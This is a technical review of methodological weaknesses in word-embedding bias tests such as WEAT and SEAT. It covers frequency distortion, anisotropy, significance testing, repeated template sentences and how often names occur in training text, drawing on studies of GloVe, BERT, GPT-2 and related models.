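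A test on images gave a very different pattern. CLIP, which OpenAI trained on 400 million pairs of images and captions, places pictures and words in the same space. Wolfe and colleagues used it to compare pictures of White and Black people with pleasant and unpleasant words, and got a d of 1.05 in favour of White people. But at Level 2, the pictures of both groups lean strongly towards the unpleasant words, at −1.27 for White people and −1.40 for Black people. The cosines with pleasant and unpleasant words are .16 and .18 for the White images and .14 and .16 for the Black ones, a difference of .02 for both groups to two decimals.

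Adding the phrase "a picture that brings to mind" before each attribute word reversed d for Level 1 to −1.20, now in favour of Black people, though both groups still leaned towards the unpleasant words. When two groups lean almost equally, a small change in the input can reverse the sign of d.

### Why Black names have cosines near zero

Wolfe and colleagues suggest that Black names are underrepresented in GloVe's training text, which leaves too little data on how these names occur with other words. They therefore recommend more diverse training text over aggressive filtering of the existing text. If they are right, two of the four explanations for asymmetric results, uneven text and a representation gap, both apply to the GloVe result.

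A simple model shows how scarce data could lower the cosines. Suppose that a name's vector is the sum of a meaningful part, v, and random noise, e, which has no relation to the attribute words. The cosine with any attribute word a then shrinks by about the same factor:

$$\cos(v+e,a)\approx k\cos(v,a),\qquad k=\frac{\lVert v\rVert}{\sqrt{\lVert v\rVert^2+\lVert e\rVert^2}}$$

If Black names had the same underlying associations as White names, k would have to be about 0.11 to reduce the cosine from .18 to .02. Noise would then make up roughly 99% of the vector's squared length. But Lepori found that, in a version of GloVe trained on far less text, Black women's names lie closer to female words than Black men's names do, which is hard to reconcile with that much noise. Random noise may contribute but probably isn't the whole explanation.

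A word's rarity can also systematically lower its cosines with common words. Valentini, Sosa and colleagues (2022), in *Investigating the Frequency Distortion of Word Embeddings*, trained GloVe and two other static embeddings on English Wikipedia. In GloVe, words of similar frequency had moderate to high cosines on average, while pairs of a common and a rare word had low ones. They then shuffled all the words in the corpus, which destroyed every real association but kept each word's frequency. Cosines still depended on frequency, and common words still lay close to one another. A rare name could therefore have a low cosine with a common word such as "love", regardless of how people write about those who have the name.

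Frequency can affect the gap in pleasantness too. Valentini and colleagues measured gender bias as closeness to "she" minus closeness to "he", and deleted sentences containing "he" until "he" was about a thousand times rarer. In GloVe, common words moved towards the more frequent pronoun and rare words towards the less frequent one. "War" and "battle" scored as more female than "hostess". In the race test, the same effect would draw common names towards whichever attribute set is more frequent.

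Pleasant words are generally more common in English than unpleasant ones, so if word embeddings place words of similar frequency close together, White names would move towards the pleasant words and rarer Black names towards the unpleasant ones. Van Loon, Giorgi and colleagues (2022), in *Negative Associations in Word Embeddings Predict anti-Black Bias Across Regions*, found evidence of this on Twitter. They fitted word2vec models to tweets from 214 US metropolitan areas and ran the race test in each area. Areas with higher scores showed more bias on the IAT (a correlation of 0.23) but, oddly, less racial resentment in surveys (−0.19). Neither relationship was significant once they controlled for how often Black names occurred relative to White ones, which suggests that the test was largely measuring how rare Black names were in each area's tweets.

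Gender tests have a similar weakness. *The Undesirable Dependence on Frequency of Gender Bias Metrics* (2023) reports that in GloVe, common words tend to score as male and rare words as female. It also reports that gender scores can show a bias in shuffled text, which has none. Rare names could therefore score as more feminine than common ones, whatever gender they belong to.

The distortion may differ in contextual models. *Problems with Cosine as a Measure of Embedding Similarity* (Zhou, Ethayarajh and colleagues, 2022) compared cosines from BERT with human judgements of similarity and found that the cosines were too low for frequent words. An explanation based on word frequency in GloVe therefore can't be assumed to apply to BERT.

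Low cosines could also reflect the contexts in which people use the names. If Black names occurred mostly in lists or sports results, for instance, they would seldom share a context with either "love" or "evil", however often they appeared. Comparing Black and White names of the same frequency would help separate the effects of context and frequency, since any remaining difference could not come from frequency alone.

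### Dividing by the standard deviation

The race gaps of .04 and .06 are small on a scale from −1 to 1, but they produce a large d because the formula divides them by the standard deviation of the names' associations. *Understanding Undesirable Word Embedding Associations* (Ethayarajh, Duvenaud and Hirst, 2019) shows that when each target set contains only one word, d is always 2 or −2, because the standard deviation of two numbers is half the difference between them. In one of its examples, "dog" and "cat" differ by only .001 in their association with "womanly" and "manly", yet d is 2.0, the highest possible value.

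The result can also depend on the attribute words. "Door" is more male than "curtain" if the attributes are "masculine" and "feminine", but more female if they are "woman" and "man", and the effect size d is at its maximum in both cases.

Ethayarajh and colleagues conclude that the WEAT systematically overestimates bias. They also prove that, in their model of static embeddings, a word with no bias gets a score of zero only if the two attribute words are equally frequent. They note that pairs such as "man" and "woman" roughly meet this condition, but pleasant and unpleasant words may not.

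The one-word case is an extreme, and tests of names use longer lists. For two target sets of equal size, let g be the gap between their average associations and w the typical spread within a set. Then

$$d=\frac{g}{\sqrt{w^2+g^2/4}}$$

Here, d uses the standard deviation that divides by the number of names. Dividing by one less, as some implementations do, makes little difference for long lists. If w is zero, d is 2 however small the gap is. Schröder and colleagues likewise note that d rises as the associations within each set become more alike, even if the two groups are no easier to tell apart.

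In GloVe, the published cosines give a gap of .09 between flowers and insects, about twice the gap of .04 in the main race test. But scores also vary about twice as much within the flower and insect sets as within the sets of names (roughly .04 against .02), so the effect sizes (d) are nearly the same, at 1.50 and 1.40. These estimates are rough because the published cosines have only two decimals.

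The large d for race is still meaningful because it shows that White names consistently lie further towards the pleasant words than Black names do. It even understates the separation compared with the usual measure in psychology, which divides the gap by the spread within groups alone and would give about 1.96 instead of 1.40. But a consistent difference can be small, and d doesn't measure how large a difference in cosine has to be before it matters.

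Dividing by the spread also limits the representation-gap explanation, because near-zero cosines alone are not enough to explain an asymmetric result. If every association among Black names shrank by the same factor, the gap between men's and women's names would shrink along with the spread, and d would stay the same. Poor embeddings can produce a null result within one race only if they also add noise or blur the distinction between men's and women's names.

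### When all the vectors point one way

Cosines are easiest to interpret when unrelated words have values near zero. In many contextual models, almost any two vectors have a high cosine because they share a strong common direction, a property called anisotropy. For example, the vectors (1, 0) and (−1, 0) are opposites, with a cosine of −1. If each gets a third entry of 10, their cosine becomes 99/101, or about .98. Adding the same entry to all vectors of length 1 compresses their cosines from a range of −1 to 1 into a range of about .98 to 1.

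Dividing by the standard deviation would undo this compression if it affected every word equally, but the common direction is stronger in some vectors than in others, and these differences can outweigh differences in meaning. *Calibrating WEAT Against Anisotropy*, by Ono, Ross and Saiki (2026), gives the average cosine between randomly sampled vectors as .19 in the smaller GloVe, .82 in BERT and .997 in GPT-2.

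Wolfe and colleagues found the same problem in the smallest GPT-2. In all three race tests, the mean cosine with both pleasant and unpleasant words is .97 for White names and .98 for Black names. The values of d are 0.23, −0.19 and 0.04, none significant. In the largest GPT-2, the cosines are between .20 and .25, and the same tests give d values of 0.91, 0.64 and 0.65, all significant. The null results in the smallest model are therefore poor evidence that it has no racial association. Its cosines are so close to 1 that they are another reason to distrust the asymmetric result Tan and Celis obtained from the smallest model.

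A few entries in each vector cause much of the distortion in cosine similarity. *All Bark and No Bite* (2021) calls them "rogue dimensions" and reports that they react strongly to full stops and to the first position in the input. In most layers of GPT-2, the average cosine similarity between two words in first position is above .99, compared with .623 for words elsewhere. Changing a template from "This is Katie" to "Katie is here" moves the name into first position, which alone can change its vector considerably.

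Ono and colleagues tried to correct for anisotropy by whitening. They subtract the average vector and then rescale the space so that the embeddings vary equally in every direction. They ran the ten original WEATs on seven models before and after this step. Of the 70 results, 12 lost significance and 10 gained it, and eight of the losses were in race tests. The race results changed as follows:

| Model | 32 names, before → after | 16 names, 25 words, before → after |
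|---|---|---|
| GloVe, 6 billion tokens | 0.95* → 0.24 | 1.32* → 0.81* |
| BERT | 0.55* → −0.30 | 1.19* → 0.31 |
| GPT-2 | 1.24* → 0.57* | 0.94* → −0.33 |

After whitening, the expected link between flowers and pleasant words in GPT-2 rose from 0.25 to 1.13. Cosines also agreed better with human ratings of how related two words are, with the correlation in GPT-2 rising from .26 to .62. These improvements make it less likely that the race results were weaker because whitening damaged the vectors.

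Valentini and colleagues found that the two directions with the most variation in static embeddings are closely associated with word frequency. Whitening shrinks these directions, so part of the race effect it removed may have come from name frequency. But whitening would also shrink a dominant direction that carried real information about race, and it magnifies weak directions, which may be mostly noise. Ono and colleagues leave the cause open and recommend reporting scores both with and without whitening.

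### When a relative score is the right one

The WEAT gives a relative score because the IAT does. On the IAT, a person who likes both groups can still score high by liking one more than the other. Using a relative score let Caliskan and colleagues compare results from text with results from people. Wolfe and colleagues also see Level 1's sensitivity to small differences as a benefit. In the largest GPT-2, Level 1 detects racial associations in the same direction as those in people, although neither group shows a significant association on its own.

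Subtracting one group's score from the other's also cancels errors that affect both equally. If the list of pleasant words lies closer to all names than the unpleasant list does, this distorts each group's own lean but not the gap between them. This may be why the gap in GloVe stays between .04 and .06 while the lean of Black names changes direction. Level 1 is also needed to interpret an asymmetric result at Level 2, because it tests the difference between the groups directly. A significant lean for White names and a null result for Black names don't establish that the groups differ, since the two results could fall just on either side of the significance threshold.

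Problems arise when researchers use the score for another purpose. *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias* (2020) describes how the WEAT was first used to indicate that embeddings reproduce IAT results and later came to be used to predict bias, "via a somewhat muddy logical journey". A relative score is also unsuitable for testing whether an association exists on one side only.

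In *Based on billions of words on the internet, people = men*, Bailey, Williams and Cimpian (2022) expected words for women to be tied to traits that people consider feminine, and words for men to be about equally close to all traits. To test the two expectations separately, they compared raw cosines in fastText, a static embedding trained on 630 billion words of web text. They used 145 traits whose gender stereotype three raters agreed on. Words for women were closer to the feminine traits than to the masculine ones by .016, a statistically significant difference. The difference for words for men was only .003 and was not significant.

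A WEAT on the same data also showed the usual gender stereotypes, but its double subtraction combines the difference for women and the difference for men into one score. That score would be about the same if each contributed half. Bailey and colleagues had to keep the cosines separate to see that nearly all of it came from the words for women.

They also considered whether frequency could explain another of their results, that words for people in general, such as "person", lie closer to words for men than to words for women. Words for men were not significantly more frequent in their corpus. They added that noisier vectors for women's words would not produce the result by themselves, because the noise would have to shift the cosines in one direction. But noise can pull positive cosines towards zero. This matters little for their word lists, which were similar in frequency, but Black and White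 names often differ in frequency. A lower raw cosine for a Black name may reflect a noisier vector, so comparisons of raw cosines also need names of similar frequency.

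## Chance, small name lists and one-sided tests

An asymmetric result usually comes from running a separate significance test on each group's names and finding that only one result is significant. This alone does not show that the model treats the groups differently. The difference between a significant and a nonsignificant result may itself not be significant, and Gelman and Stern (2006) pointed out that overlooking this is a common mistake.

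In an example from Gelman's blog, one experiment estimates an effect of 25 and another an effect of 10, each with a standard error of 10. (The standard error is the typical amount by which an estimate misses the true value by chance.) The first effect is significant, with p = 0.012, and the second is not. But the difference of 15 between them has a standard error of √(10² + 10²), or about 14, so chance could easily explain it. The mistake also matters for results far from the significance threshold. Gelman notes in *It's not just p=0.048 vs. p=0.052* (2019) that two runs of the same experiment can give p-values of 0.2 and 0.005 when their estimates are only 1.1 standard errors apart.

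### Testing the difference directly

The right test compares the two gender gaps with each other. With a bar for the average association in each group of names, and B, W, m and f for Black, White, men's and women's, the difference is

$$D=(\bar s_{Bm}-\bar s_{Bf})-(\bar s_{Wm}-\bar s_{Wf}),\qquad \text{SE}(D)=\sqrt{\sum_g \frac{\sigma_g^2}{n_g}}$$

Here $\sigma_g$ is the standard deviation of the associations within group g, and $n_g$ is the number of names in it. If D is more than about two standard errors from zero, the gaps differ significantly at the usual 0.05 level.

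This calculation needs the association of every name, but most papers publish only d. A rough version needs only d and the number of names in each group, n. If the associations have a standard deviation of σ, the average association of n names has a variance of σ²/n, and the gap between two such averages has a variance of 2σ²/n. Since d is this gap divided by σ, its standard error is about √(2/n). The difference between two independent values of d then has a standard error of about 2/√n.

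In BERT-base's sentence vectors, Tan and Celis found a significant score of +0.89 for Black names and a nonsignificant +0.14 for White names, a gap of 0.75. With 8 names a side, the standard error of that gap would be 0.71. Tan and Celis name the sources of their lists but not the lengths. May and colleagues took 15 women's names for each race from the same main source, so 15 is a reasonable guess. The standard error is then 0.52, the gap is 1.45 standard errors, and p is about 0.15. (The formula overstates the error for large scores, because d can't exceed 2. Allowing for this gives 1.6 standard errors and a p of about 0.10.)

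A gap of 0.75 would reach p = 0.05 with about 28 names a side. A study would need about 56 a side to have an 80% chance of detecting a true gap of that size.

Short lists can produce different results for Black and White names even when the true effect is the same for both. With 15 names a side and a one-sided threshold of 0.01, a test passes only if d reaches about 0.85. Suppose the true d is 0.8, a large effect, for both Black and White names. Each test would then pass only about 44% of the time, so in about half of such studies one test would pass and the other would fail.

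### Strong associations that can't be significant

Because the permutation test in these studies is one-sided, even a strong association gets a p-value near 1 if it runs in the unexpected direction. In the invented example with Emily, Anne, Keisha and Latoya, the test statistic was 0.20 and p was 1/6. If Keisha and Latoya form the first set instead, the gap between the names is the same size, but the statistic becomes −0.20. All six splits score at least −0.20, so p is 1.

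Tan and Celis report scores as low as −1.57. In one test on the smaller GPT-2, they compared White and Black names with words for career and family. The score was −1.34, meaning Black names were closer to the career words and White names to the family words. This test used the 32 names per group from the original race test, so the standard error is about 0.25 and the score is more than five standard errors below zero. Chance would almost never produce such a score, but Tan and Celis class it with the null results in their published table.

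The same problem affects their conclusion that pleasantness is not stereotypically linked with gender. Even with only 8 names a side, GloVe's score of −1.31 in favour of women's names is 2.6 standard errors from zero and would be significant at the 0.01 level in a two-sided test.

A one-sided test is reasonable when a study predicts the direction, as Caliskan and colleagues did when they tried to reproduce IAT results. But there is no such prediction about whether men's or women's names should be more pleasant within each race. A two-sided test counts the shuffles whose result is at least as far from zero as the observed one, in either direction. Readers who have the exact one-sided p-value can approximate the two-sided one by doubling the smaller of p and 1 − p. May and colleagues released exact p-values for every test, but Tan and Celis's tables mark only which tests passed.

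### Eight sentences from one name

SEAT puts each name into eight template sentences, which turns 15 names into 120 sentences. The permutation test then shuffles the sentences as if they contained 120 different names. But if the model places "Latisha is here" near the pleasant words, it will probably place "This is Latisha" near them too. The extra sentences show how much the template matters, but they add little information about Black women's names in general.

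Treating the sentences as independent makes it much easier to reach significance. The table gives the approximate d that a one-sided test needs at the 0.01 level:

| Names a side | Bare names | Eight sentences per name |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1.16 | 0.41 |
| 15 | 0.85 | 0.30 |
| 32 | 0.58 | 0.21 |

The results of May and colleagues fit these thresholds. In ELMo, the test of the angry Black woman stereotype gave effect sizes of 0.53 for bare names and 0.52 for sentences, but only the sentence result was significant. The race test on the Universal Sentence Encoder, a Google model from 2018, gave 0.52 for bare names and 0.32 for sentences, and again only the sentence result was significant, even though its effect was smaller. In general, they found that sentence tests gave more significant results, while bare names gave larger effects.

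If all eight sentences for a name had the same score, a test with a nominal false-positive rate of 1% would have an actual rate of about 21%. Real sentences vary more than that, so the true rate lies between 1% and 21%. In *Measuring Distances in High Dimensional Spaces*, Green, Hobbs and colleagues simulated an extreme case of the problem by including every observation twice. An ordinary permutation test at the 5% level then found a difference between identical groups 73% of the time. When they kept the two copies together in each shuffle, the rate fell to 4%. Their measure adds up differences over 50 dimensions, which makes the inflation worse than for a single association score, but shuffling names while keeping all the sentences for each name together also solves the problem for SEAT.

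With 120 sentences a side, the threshold at p = 0.01 is about 0.30, so a score of +0.31 for Black names in the smaller GPT-2 could pass. The same model's score of +0.28 for White names, from its sentence vectors, fell just short. If the 15 names are the only independent data, +0.31 is less than one standard error from zero, with a p of about 0.2. The matching score for White names was −0.31. A two-sided test on the 120 sentences would require about 0.33 in either direction, so neither +0.31 nor −0.31 would pass, and the two groups would get the same result.

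Repeated sentences also complicate the comparison of +0.89 with +0.14 in BERT-base. The standard error of 0.52 assumes that all the variation comes from the names. If the sentences were independent, the standard error would be only 0.18, and the gap of 0.75 would be highly significant. The true standard error lies between the two, and calculating it would require the scores for individual names.

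CEAT has a related weakness, because Guo and Caliskan redrew the Reddit contexts many times for each test but always used the same 12 names a side. More draws reduce the error from the contexts but not the error from the choice of names. The gap of 0.58 between BERT's science and arts scores for Black and White names is only one standard error if the names account for all the variation, but more if much of the variation comes from the contexts.

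### One hundred samples of the same names

The 100 samples behind each of Lepori's p-values overlap heavily. For the name tests, each sample used 10 of the 13 names in each group, so any two samples share about 7.7 names per group on average. The female words overlap even more, because each sample used 10 of 11. The sign test treats the samples as independent, even though nearly all of them contain the same evidence.

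Suppose gender makes no difference to how close names are to female words, but by chance the 13 men's names on the list are closer by one standard error. Chance produces a gap at least that large, in either direction, about a third of the time. If each name contributes independently, the men's names will be closer in about 97 of the 100 samples, and the sign test will give a p-value below 10⁻²⁰. Across all the gaps that chance could produce, the sign test would give a p-value below 0.001 about 80% of the time.

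The p-values in Lepori's name tests are almost no evidence of whether other names would give the same result. Drawing more samples from the existing lists would only make the p-values smaller. A better test would shuffle the 26 names between the men's and women's lists and repeat the whole analysis for each shuffle.

### The choice of words

A permutation test that shuffles names keeps the attribute words fixed, so its p-value doesn't account for how other attribute words might change the result. May and colleagues found signs of this problem in ELMo. The three race tests all use White and Black names with pleasant and unpleasant words, and the first has the longest lists, so it should detect a real association most easily. But on sentences, the p-value was 1 for the first test, 0.97 for the second and 10⁻⁴ for the third. The second and third tests use much the same names but different attribute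 words. May and colleagues concluded that the results may not generalise beyond the specific words and sentences in the tests.

Some of the word lists are also questionable. For the angry Black woman test, one of the researchers chose opposites of words such as "aggressive" and "domineering" using an online thesaurus. The resulting list includes "calm" and "friendly" but also "servile" and "submissive". A model could therefore get a high score by linking White women's names with submissiveness, even if it doesn't link Black women's names with anger.

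The names in the within-race comparisons aren't perfectly matched, because Tan and Celis took the White men's names from a different source. Any difference between the sources, such as how common the names are, would affect the score for White names but not for Black names.

An error in a word list provided one small check of this kind on Lepori's results. The list of female words in the original publication had "niece" in place of "aunt" and lacked "grandmother". Correcting it changed the values slightly but none of the conclusions. This suggests that no single female word drives the result, although it doesn't test the choice of names.

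### Many tests and too little data

Tan and Celis computed 92 scores for each of six contextual models and 60 for GloVe, or 612 in total. If the false-positive rate were really 1%, about six would be significant by chance. Roughly a third were, so chance alone can't explain the overall pattern. But it might explain ELMo's results. Only about 7 of its 92 scores (8%) were significant, and repeated sentences could raise the false-positive rate enough to produce that many.

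May and colleagues corrected for the number of tests with the Holm–Bonferroni method, which compares the smallest p-value with 0.01 divided by the number of tests, the next smallest with 0.01 divided by one fewer, and so on until one fails. This reduces the risk of chance findings from running many tests, but it doesn't correct for repeated sentences, and it can make significance impossible to reach with short lists of names. Sixteen names can be split into two sets of eight in 12,870 ways, so p cannot fall below about 0.00008. With more than 128 tests in the correction, even a perfect separation between the two sets would fail. This is probably why, after correction, the link between men's names and careers in GloVe was still significant for sentences (d = 1.74) but not for bare names, even though the effect for bare names was larger (d = 1.81).

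Low power, meaning a small chance of detecting a real effect, is also a problem in tests of what models do. *Is Your Classifier Actually Biased?* (Ethayarajh, 2020) gives the example of a system that works out which person a pronoun refers to and is 5 percentage points more accurate on sentences that match gender stereotypes. Ethayarajh calculated that a researcher would need at least 11,903 test sentences to establish with 95% confidence that this system is biased. That is about 3.8 times as many as in WinoBias, then the largest dataset for this purpose, which could confirm only a gap of 9.75 points or more.

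These figures are very conservative because Ethayarajh used a bound that holds for any distribution of errors and assumed the largest possible variance. With the usual normal approximation, only about 1,540 independent sentences would be needed, fewer than the 3,160 in WinoBias. His more general point, that a measured bias of zero in a small sample doesn't show that the true bias is zero, still applies to name tests.

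A Bayesian multilevel model could handle several of these problems at once. It would estimate how much the associations vary between names, between templates and between attribute words, and give a range of plausible values for D. If the lists were too short, the range would include both zero and large differences. The result would depend partly on the prior (the assumption about likely values before seeing the data), especially with only 8 or 15 names. But it would not require classifying each group's result as "significant" or "not significant".

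### Distances between average vectors

Another way to compare two groups is to average the vectors in each and measure the distance between the averages. This measure has a bias of its own, because a distance can't be negative. Even if the true averages are identical, chance differences between the names will push the measured averages apart. With μ for a group's true average vector, V for the variance of its vectors summed over all dimensions, and n for its size, the expected squared distance is

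$$E\lVert\bar x-\bar y\rVert^2=\lVert\mu_x-\mu_y\rVert^2+\frac{V_x}{n_x}+\frac{V_y}{n_y}$$

Green and colleagues showed this by splitting 500 simulated vectors at random into groups of about 50 and 450. The true distance was zero, but over 10,000 repetitions the measured squared distance averaged 0.27. Subtracting the estimated variance of each difference brought the average to zero. Resampling the data with a bootstrap doubles the bias, and whitening the vectors before measuring the distance brings it back.

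If rare names have noisier vectors, the bias will be larger for Black names than for White ones. This would make Black men's and Black women's names look further apart than they are, which could hide the lack of a gender difference or create a false one. The bias does not affect the WEAT's gap or Lepori's comparison of two fits in the same way, because both are signed differences, where errors can be positive or negative and tend to cancel out.

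### Results that pass a stricter test

The original race result in GloVe holds up against these objections. With 32 White and 32 Black names and no template sentences, its d of 1.41 is more than five standard errors from zero. It would remain significant after a correction for hundreds of tests.

There is also better evidence for an asymmetry in BERT than the scores of +0.89 and +0.14. Tan and Celis tested bare names too, which avoids the problem of repeated sentences:

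| Model | Black names | White names | Gap | Gap in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | +0.96 | −0.42 | 1.38 | 2.7 |
| BERT-large | +1.07 | −0.39 | 1.46 | 2.8 |

A positive score again means that men's names are closer to the pleasant words. With 15 names a side, both gaps pass a direct two-sided test at the 0.01 level. But these are two of the 20 comparisons that the published tables allow across models and types of vector. If there were no real differences and the comparisons were independent, there would still be about a 14% chance of finding at least one gap of 2.7 standard errors or more. The two models were also trained on the same text, so the second result does not independently confirm the first. The White men's names came from a separate source, which may partly explain the negative scores for White names.

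Lepori's results also look stronger when the test compares the races directly. BERT has a gap of 56 places in favour of Black men's names and a gap of 96 places in favour of White women's names. These gaps run in opposite directions, so they differ by 152 places in a ranking of 435. If the average positions of individual names varied as widely as the 435 positions themselves, with a standard deviation of 126 places, the standard error of this difference would be about 70 places with 13 names per group. The difference would then be 2.2 standard errors. The assumed standard deviation is probably far too high, because each name's position is an average over ten words.

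The reversal among Black names is less certain. A gap of 56 places reaches two standard errors only if the standard deviation between names is below about 71 places, and Lepori doesn't report the standard deviation. So the evidence that BERT links gender to White and Black names differently is stronger than the evidence that it places Black men's names closer to female words.

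## How rare names differ in training text and in the model

A list of Black women's names and a list of White women's names can differ several-fold in how often the names occur in a model's training text. The model has fewer examples of the rarer names to learn from, and that alone could produce different test results for the two lists. In the main study of this problem, Wolfe and Caliskan counted how often 3,757 first names occurred in the training text of the language models BERT, GPT-2, T5 and XLNet, then checked whether rarer names had different embeddings and bias scores.

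### Counts in the training text

The names come from US mortgage applications in which people stated their own race. Wolfe and Caliskan labelled each name with the race that most often went with it, and with the gender of most babies who received it in 1990. Most of the original training corpora aren't public, so they used reconstructions, such as a 2017 copy of Wikipedia for BERT and OpenWebText for GPT-2. The table gives the median number of occurrences per name, and how many times more common the typical man's name is than the typical woman's:

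| Training text | White women | Black women | White men | Black men | Men ÷ women, White | Men ÷ women, Black |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia (BERT, XLNet) | 5,968 | 1,566 | 28,455 | 21,857 | 4.8 | 14.0 |
| BookCorpus (BERT, XLNet) | 1,191 | 578 | 3,074 | 2,644 | 2.6 | 4.6 |
| OpenWebText (GPT-2) | 2,142 | 1,034 | 13,593 | 12,138 | 6.3 | 11.7 |
| C4 (T5) | 41,710 | 16,843 | 163,014 | 125,743 | 3.9 | 7.5 |

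Even when White and Black names are matched on gender, they still differ in frequency, mostly among women. In Wikipedia, the typical White woman's name is 3.8 times as common as the typical Black woman's name, but the ratio for men's names is only 1.3. In the other three corpora, the ratios are 2.1 to 2.5 for women and 1.1 to 1.3 for men. Tests that compare men's and women's names within each race also mix gender with frequency, much more so among Black names than White names. Jiang and Fellbaum's null result and Lepori's reversal both involve Black women's names, the rarest of the four groups.

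These medians are for the mortgage names, and bias tests can use very different lists. *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (2026) took names from three published sources, including the mortgage data. None of the Black names from one source, such as Jadarius, Taquan and Xzavion, were among the Black names from the other two. Names like these probably appear in Wikipedia far less often than the median of 21,857 for Black men's names, so a test that used them would have a large frequency gap for men too.

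The typical Black woman's name occurs about 11 times as often in C4 as in the smaller Wikipedia corpus, but even in C4 it is much rarer than the typical White woman's name. Larger corpora will solve much of the problem if a model needs a certain number of examples to learn about a name, but not if learning depends on how common the name is relative to others.

### Frequency and bias scores

To see whether frequency goes with bias, Wolfe and Caliskan put each name into the sentence "This person's name is ..." and took the vector of the name. They used the layer of each model whose vectors best matched human ratings of how pleasant ordinary words are. A name's score was its WEAT association divided by the standard deviation of its cosines with all the attribute words. The table gives the rank correlations between these scores and frequency:

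| Score | Names | BERT | GPT-2 | T5 | XLNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pleasant over unpleasant, 25 words per set | Asian, Black and Hispanic | .492 | −.011 | .020 | −.139 |
| Pleasant over unpleasant, 8 words per set | Asian, Black and Hispanic | −.021 | −.022 | .229 | .020 |
| Career over family | Women's | −.553 | .065 | .063 | −.333 |
| Mathematics over arts | Women's | −.311 | .139 | .094 | −.199 |
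| Science over arts | Women's | −.304 | .244 | −.080 | .164 |

The correlation of .492 means that in BERT, rarer Asian, Black and Hispanic names tend to lie closer to the unpleasant words. But it disappears with the 8-word lists, even though the model, the names and the sentence are the same. If rarity made names unpleasant in general, the correlation should appear with both sets of lists. GPT-2 has no correlation with either set. The .492 correlation also pools the three groups of names, so it could partly reflect differences between the groups rather than between common and rare names.

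For women's names, the pattern in BERT is reversed. The correlation of −.553 means that more common names lie closer to family words and further from career words, so the names that appear most often in BERT's training text are the most stereotyped. This makes sense if a model learns a stereotype from examples, because a name would have to occur often near words about home and children to pick up that association. A null result for rare names can therefore mean that the model has learned little about them, including the stereotype.

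This could produce an asymmetric result even if people wrote about Black and White women in the same way. White women's names are more common, so they would move further towards the female stereotype than Black women's names, and the gap between men's and women's names would be wider among White names. Lepori found much the same pattern when testing closeness to female words and pronouns, as did Jiang and Fellbaum.

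The results from CEAT, the test that uses Reddit comments, fit this explanation less well, because BERT's career and family score there was slightly larger for Black names than for White ones. If the comments supplied the missing information about gender, a name's frequency would matter mainly in sentences with little context, such as "This is Latisha."

The correlation of −.553 also can't isolate the effect of frequency, because common women's names differ from rare ones in other ways. They are more often White, for example, and BERT's tokenizer is more likely to keep them whole. A correlation among Black women's names alone would be a better check.

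The amount of training text does not explain why the models differ either. T5 shows no link between a name's frequency and its career score, which may be because it had enough examples of nearly every name: even the rarer names occur thousands of times in C4, its training text. But GPT-2 shows no such link either, although Black women's names are rarer in its training text than in Wikipedia. In GPT-2, women's names that are more common even lie closer to science words. The claim that more common names are more stereotyped therefore applies to BERT, and partly to XLNet, but not to language models in general.

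Wolfe and Caliskan recommend more text about underrepresented groups, but say the contexts must also be fair and diverse. BERT's results for women's names support that warning, since more text of the same kind could give Black women's names the stereotype that White women's names already have.

### How much a sentence changes a name

Rare names also respond less to the words around them. Wolfe and Caliskan collected 1,000 Reddit contexts for Taylor, a name that American parents gave to girls and boys about equally often in 1990. They then put every other name in its place, so that "I saw Taylor last week" became "I saw Latisha last week". A name's self-similarity is the average cosine between its vectors in different sentences:

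$$s(w)=\frac{1}{n^2-n}\sum_i\sum_{j\ne i}\cos(w_i,w_j)$$

Here $w_i$ is the name's vector in sentence i, and n is the number of sentences. If every vector has length 1, then 1 − s(w) equals the variance of the vectors around their average, so a high self-similarity means that the name's vector changes little from one sentence to another.

Frequency correlated negatively with self-similarity in every layer that Wolfe and Caliskan examined, from −.523 to −.763 across the four models. In the BERT layer they used for bias scores, self-similarity averaged .772 for names that the tokenizer keeps whole and .840 for names that it splits. Subtracting these from 1 gives variances of .228 and .160, so the sentence changes the representation of a split name about 30% less. All the names appeared in the same sentences, so the difference can't come from what people usually write around Black and White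 names.

Part of the difference may come from how BERT processes names that are split into pieces. BERT computes the vector for each piece partly from the pieces beside it. In a split name, some of those belong to the name itself and stay the same wherever the name appears.

Zhou and colleagues found a similar pattern for words in general, not only names, in the same work that compared BERT's cosines with human judgements. They took 39,621 words, computed BERT's vectors for each word in ten Wikipedia sentences and measured the radius of the smallest sphere that contained all ten. The vectors of common words tended to be more spread out, with a correlation of .62 between the radius and the logarithm of the word's frequency. Common words also tend to have more meanings, which would spread out their vectors too, but in a smaller set of words frequency still helped to predict the radius after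 allowing for the number of meanings.

This probably limits how much words such as "she" or "sister" in a sentence can make up for a poor name vector, although context could still matter a lot after a 30% reduction.

### The withdrawn finding about overfitting

Wolfe and Caliskan concluded that models overfit rare names, meaning that they rely too heavily on the few contexts in which those names appeared in training. High self-similarity alone can't establish this, because a name's vector will also change little with context if the model underfits the name and training has barely moved the vector from its starting value.

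To distinguish the two, Wolfe and Caliskan compared each name's vectors in later layers with its initial vector, using linear centred kernel alignment (CKA), which scores the similarity of two sets of vectors from 0 to 1. The vectors of rare names seemed to change more, with a correlation between frequency and similarity of up to .702. They reasoned that the model had processed these names heavily without making them sensitive to context, and took this as a sign of overfitting.

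A coding error had produced that result. Wolfe (2022), in *Erratum to 2021.emnlp-main.41*, reported that the code had swapped the rows and columns of the matrices before it calculated CKA. After the correction, a name's frequency did not correlate significantly with its similarity across layers. The abstract in the online record of Wolfe and Caliskan still includes the withdrawn claim that rare names "undergo more processing".

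The erratum removes the evidence that models overfit rare names rather than underfit them. The corrected result doesn't show underfitting either, because a name's initial vector is the same in all 1,000 sentences, apart from any information about its position, so CKA has little variation to compare. The erratum doesn't affect the name counts, the correlations with bias scores or the finding that representations of rare names change less with context.

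### Whether rare names blur together

Self-similarity compares one name with itself, but an asymmetric result depends more on whether the model can tell different names apart, particularly men's names from women's. Zhou, Ethayarajh and Jurafsky (2022), in *Richer Countries and Richer Representations*, tested whether BERT can tell country names apart. They used 134 names that BERT's tokenizer keeps whole, so splitting can't explain the results.

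The rarest tenth of these names had an average cosine of .610 with one another, compared with .582 for the most common tenth. Haiti's vector had a cosine of at least .7 with those of 59 other countries, while France's did with only 21. Frequency explained about 9% of the variation in how close a country's vector was to the others, even when every name appeared in the same sentences. When the researchers hid a country's name in a Wikipedia sentence, BERT filled it in correctly 42% of the time for frequently mentioned countries and 26% of the time for rarely mentioned ones.

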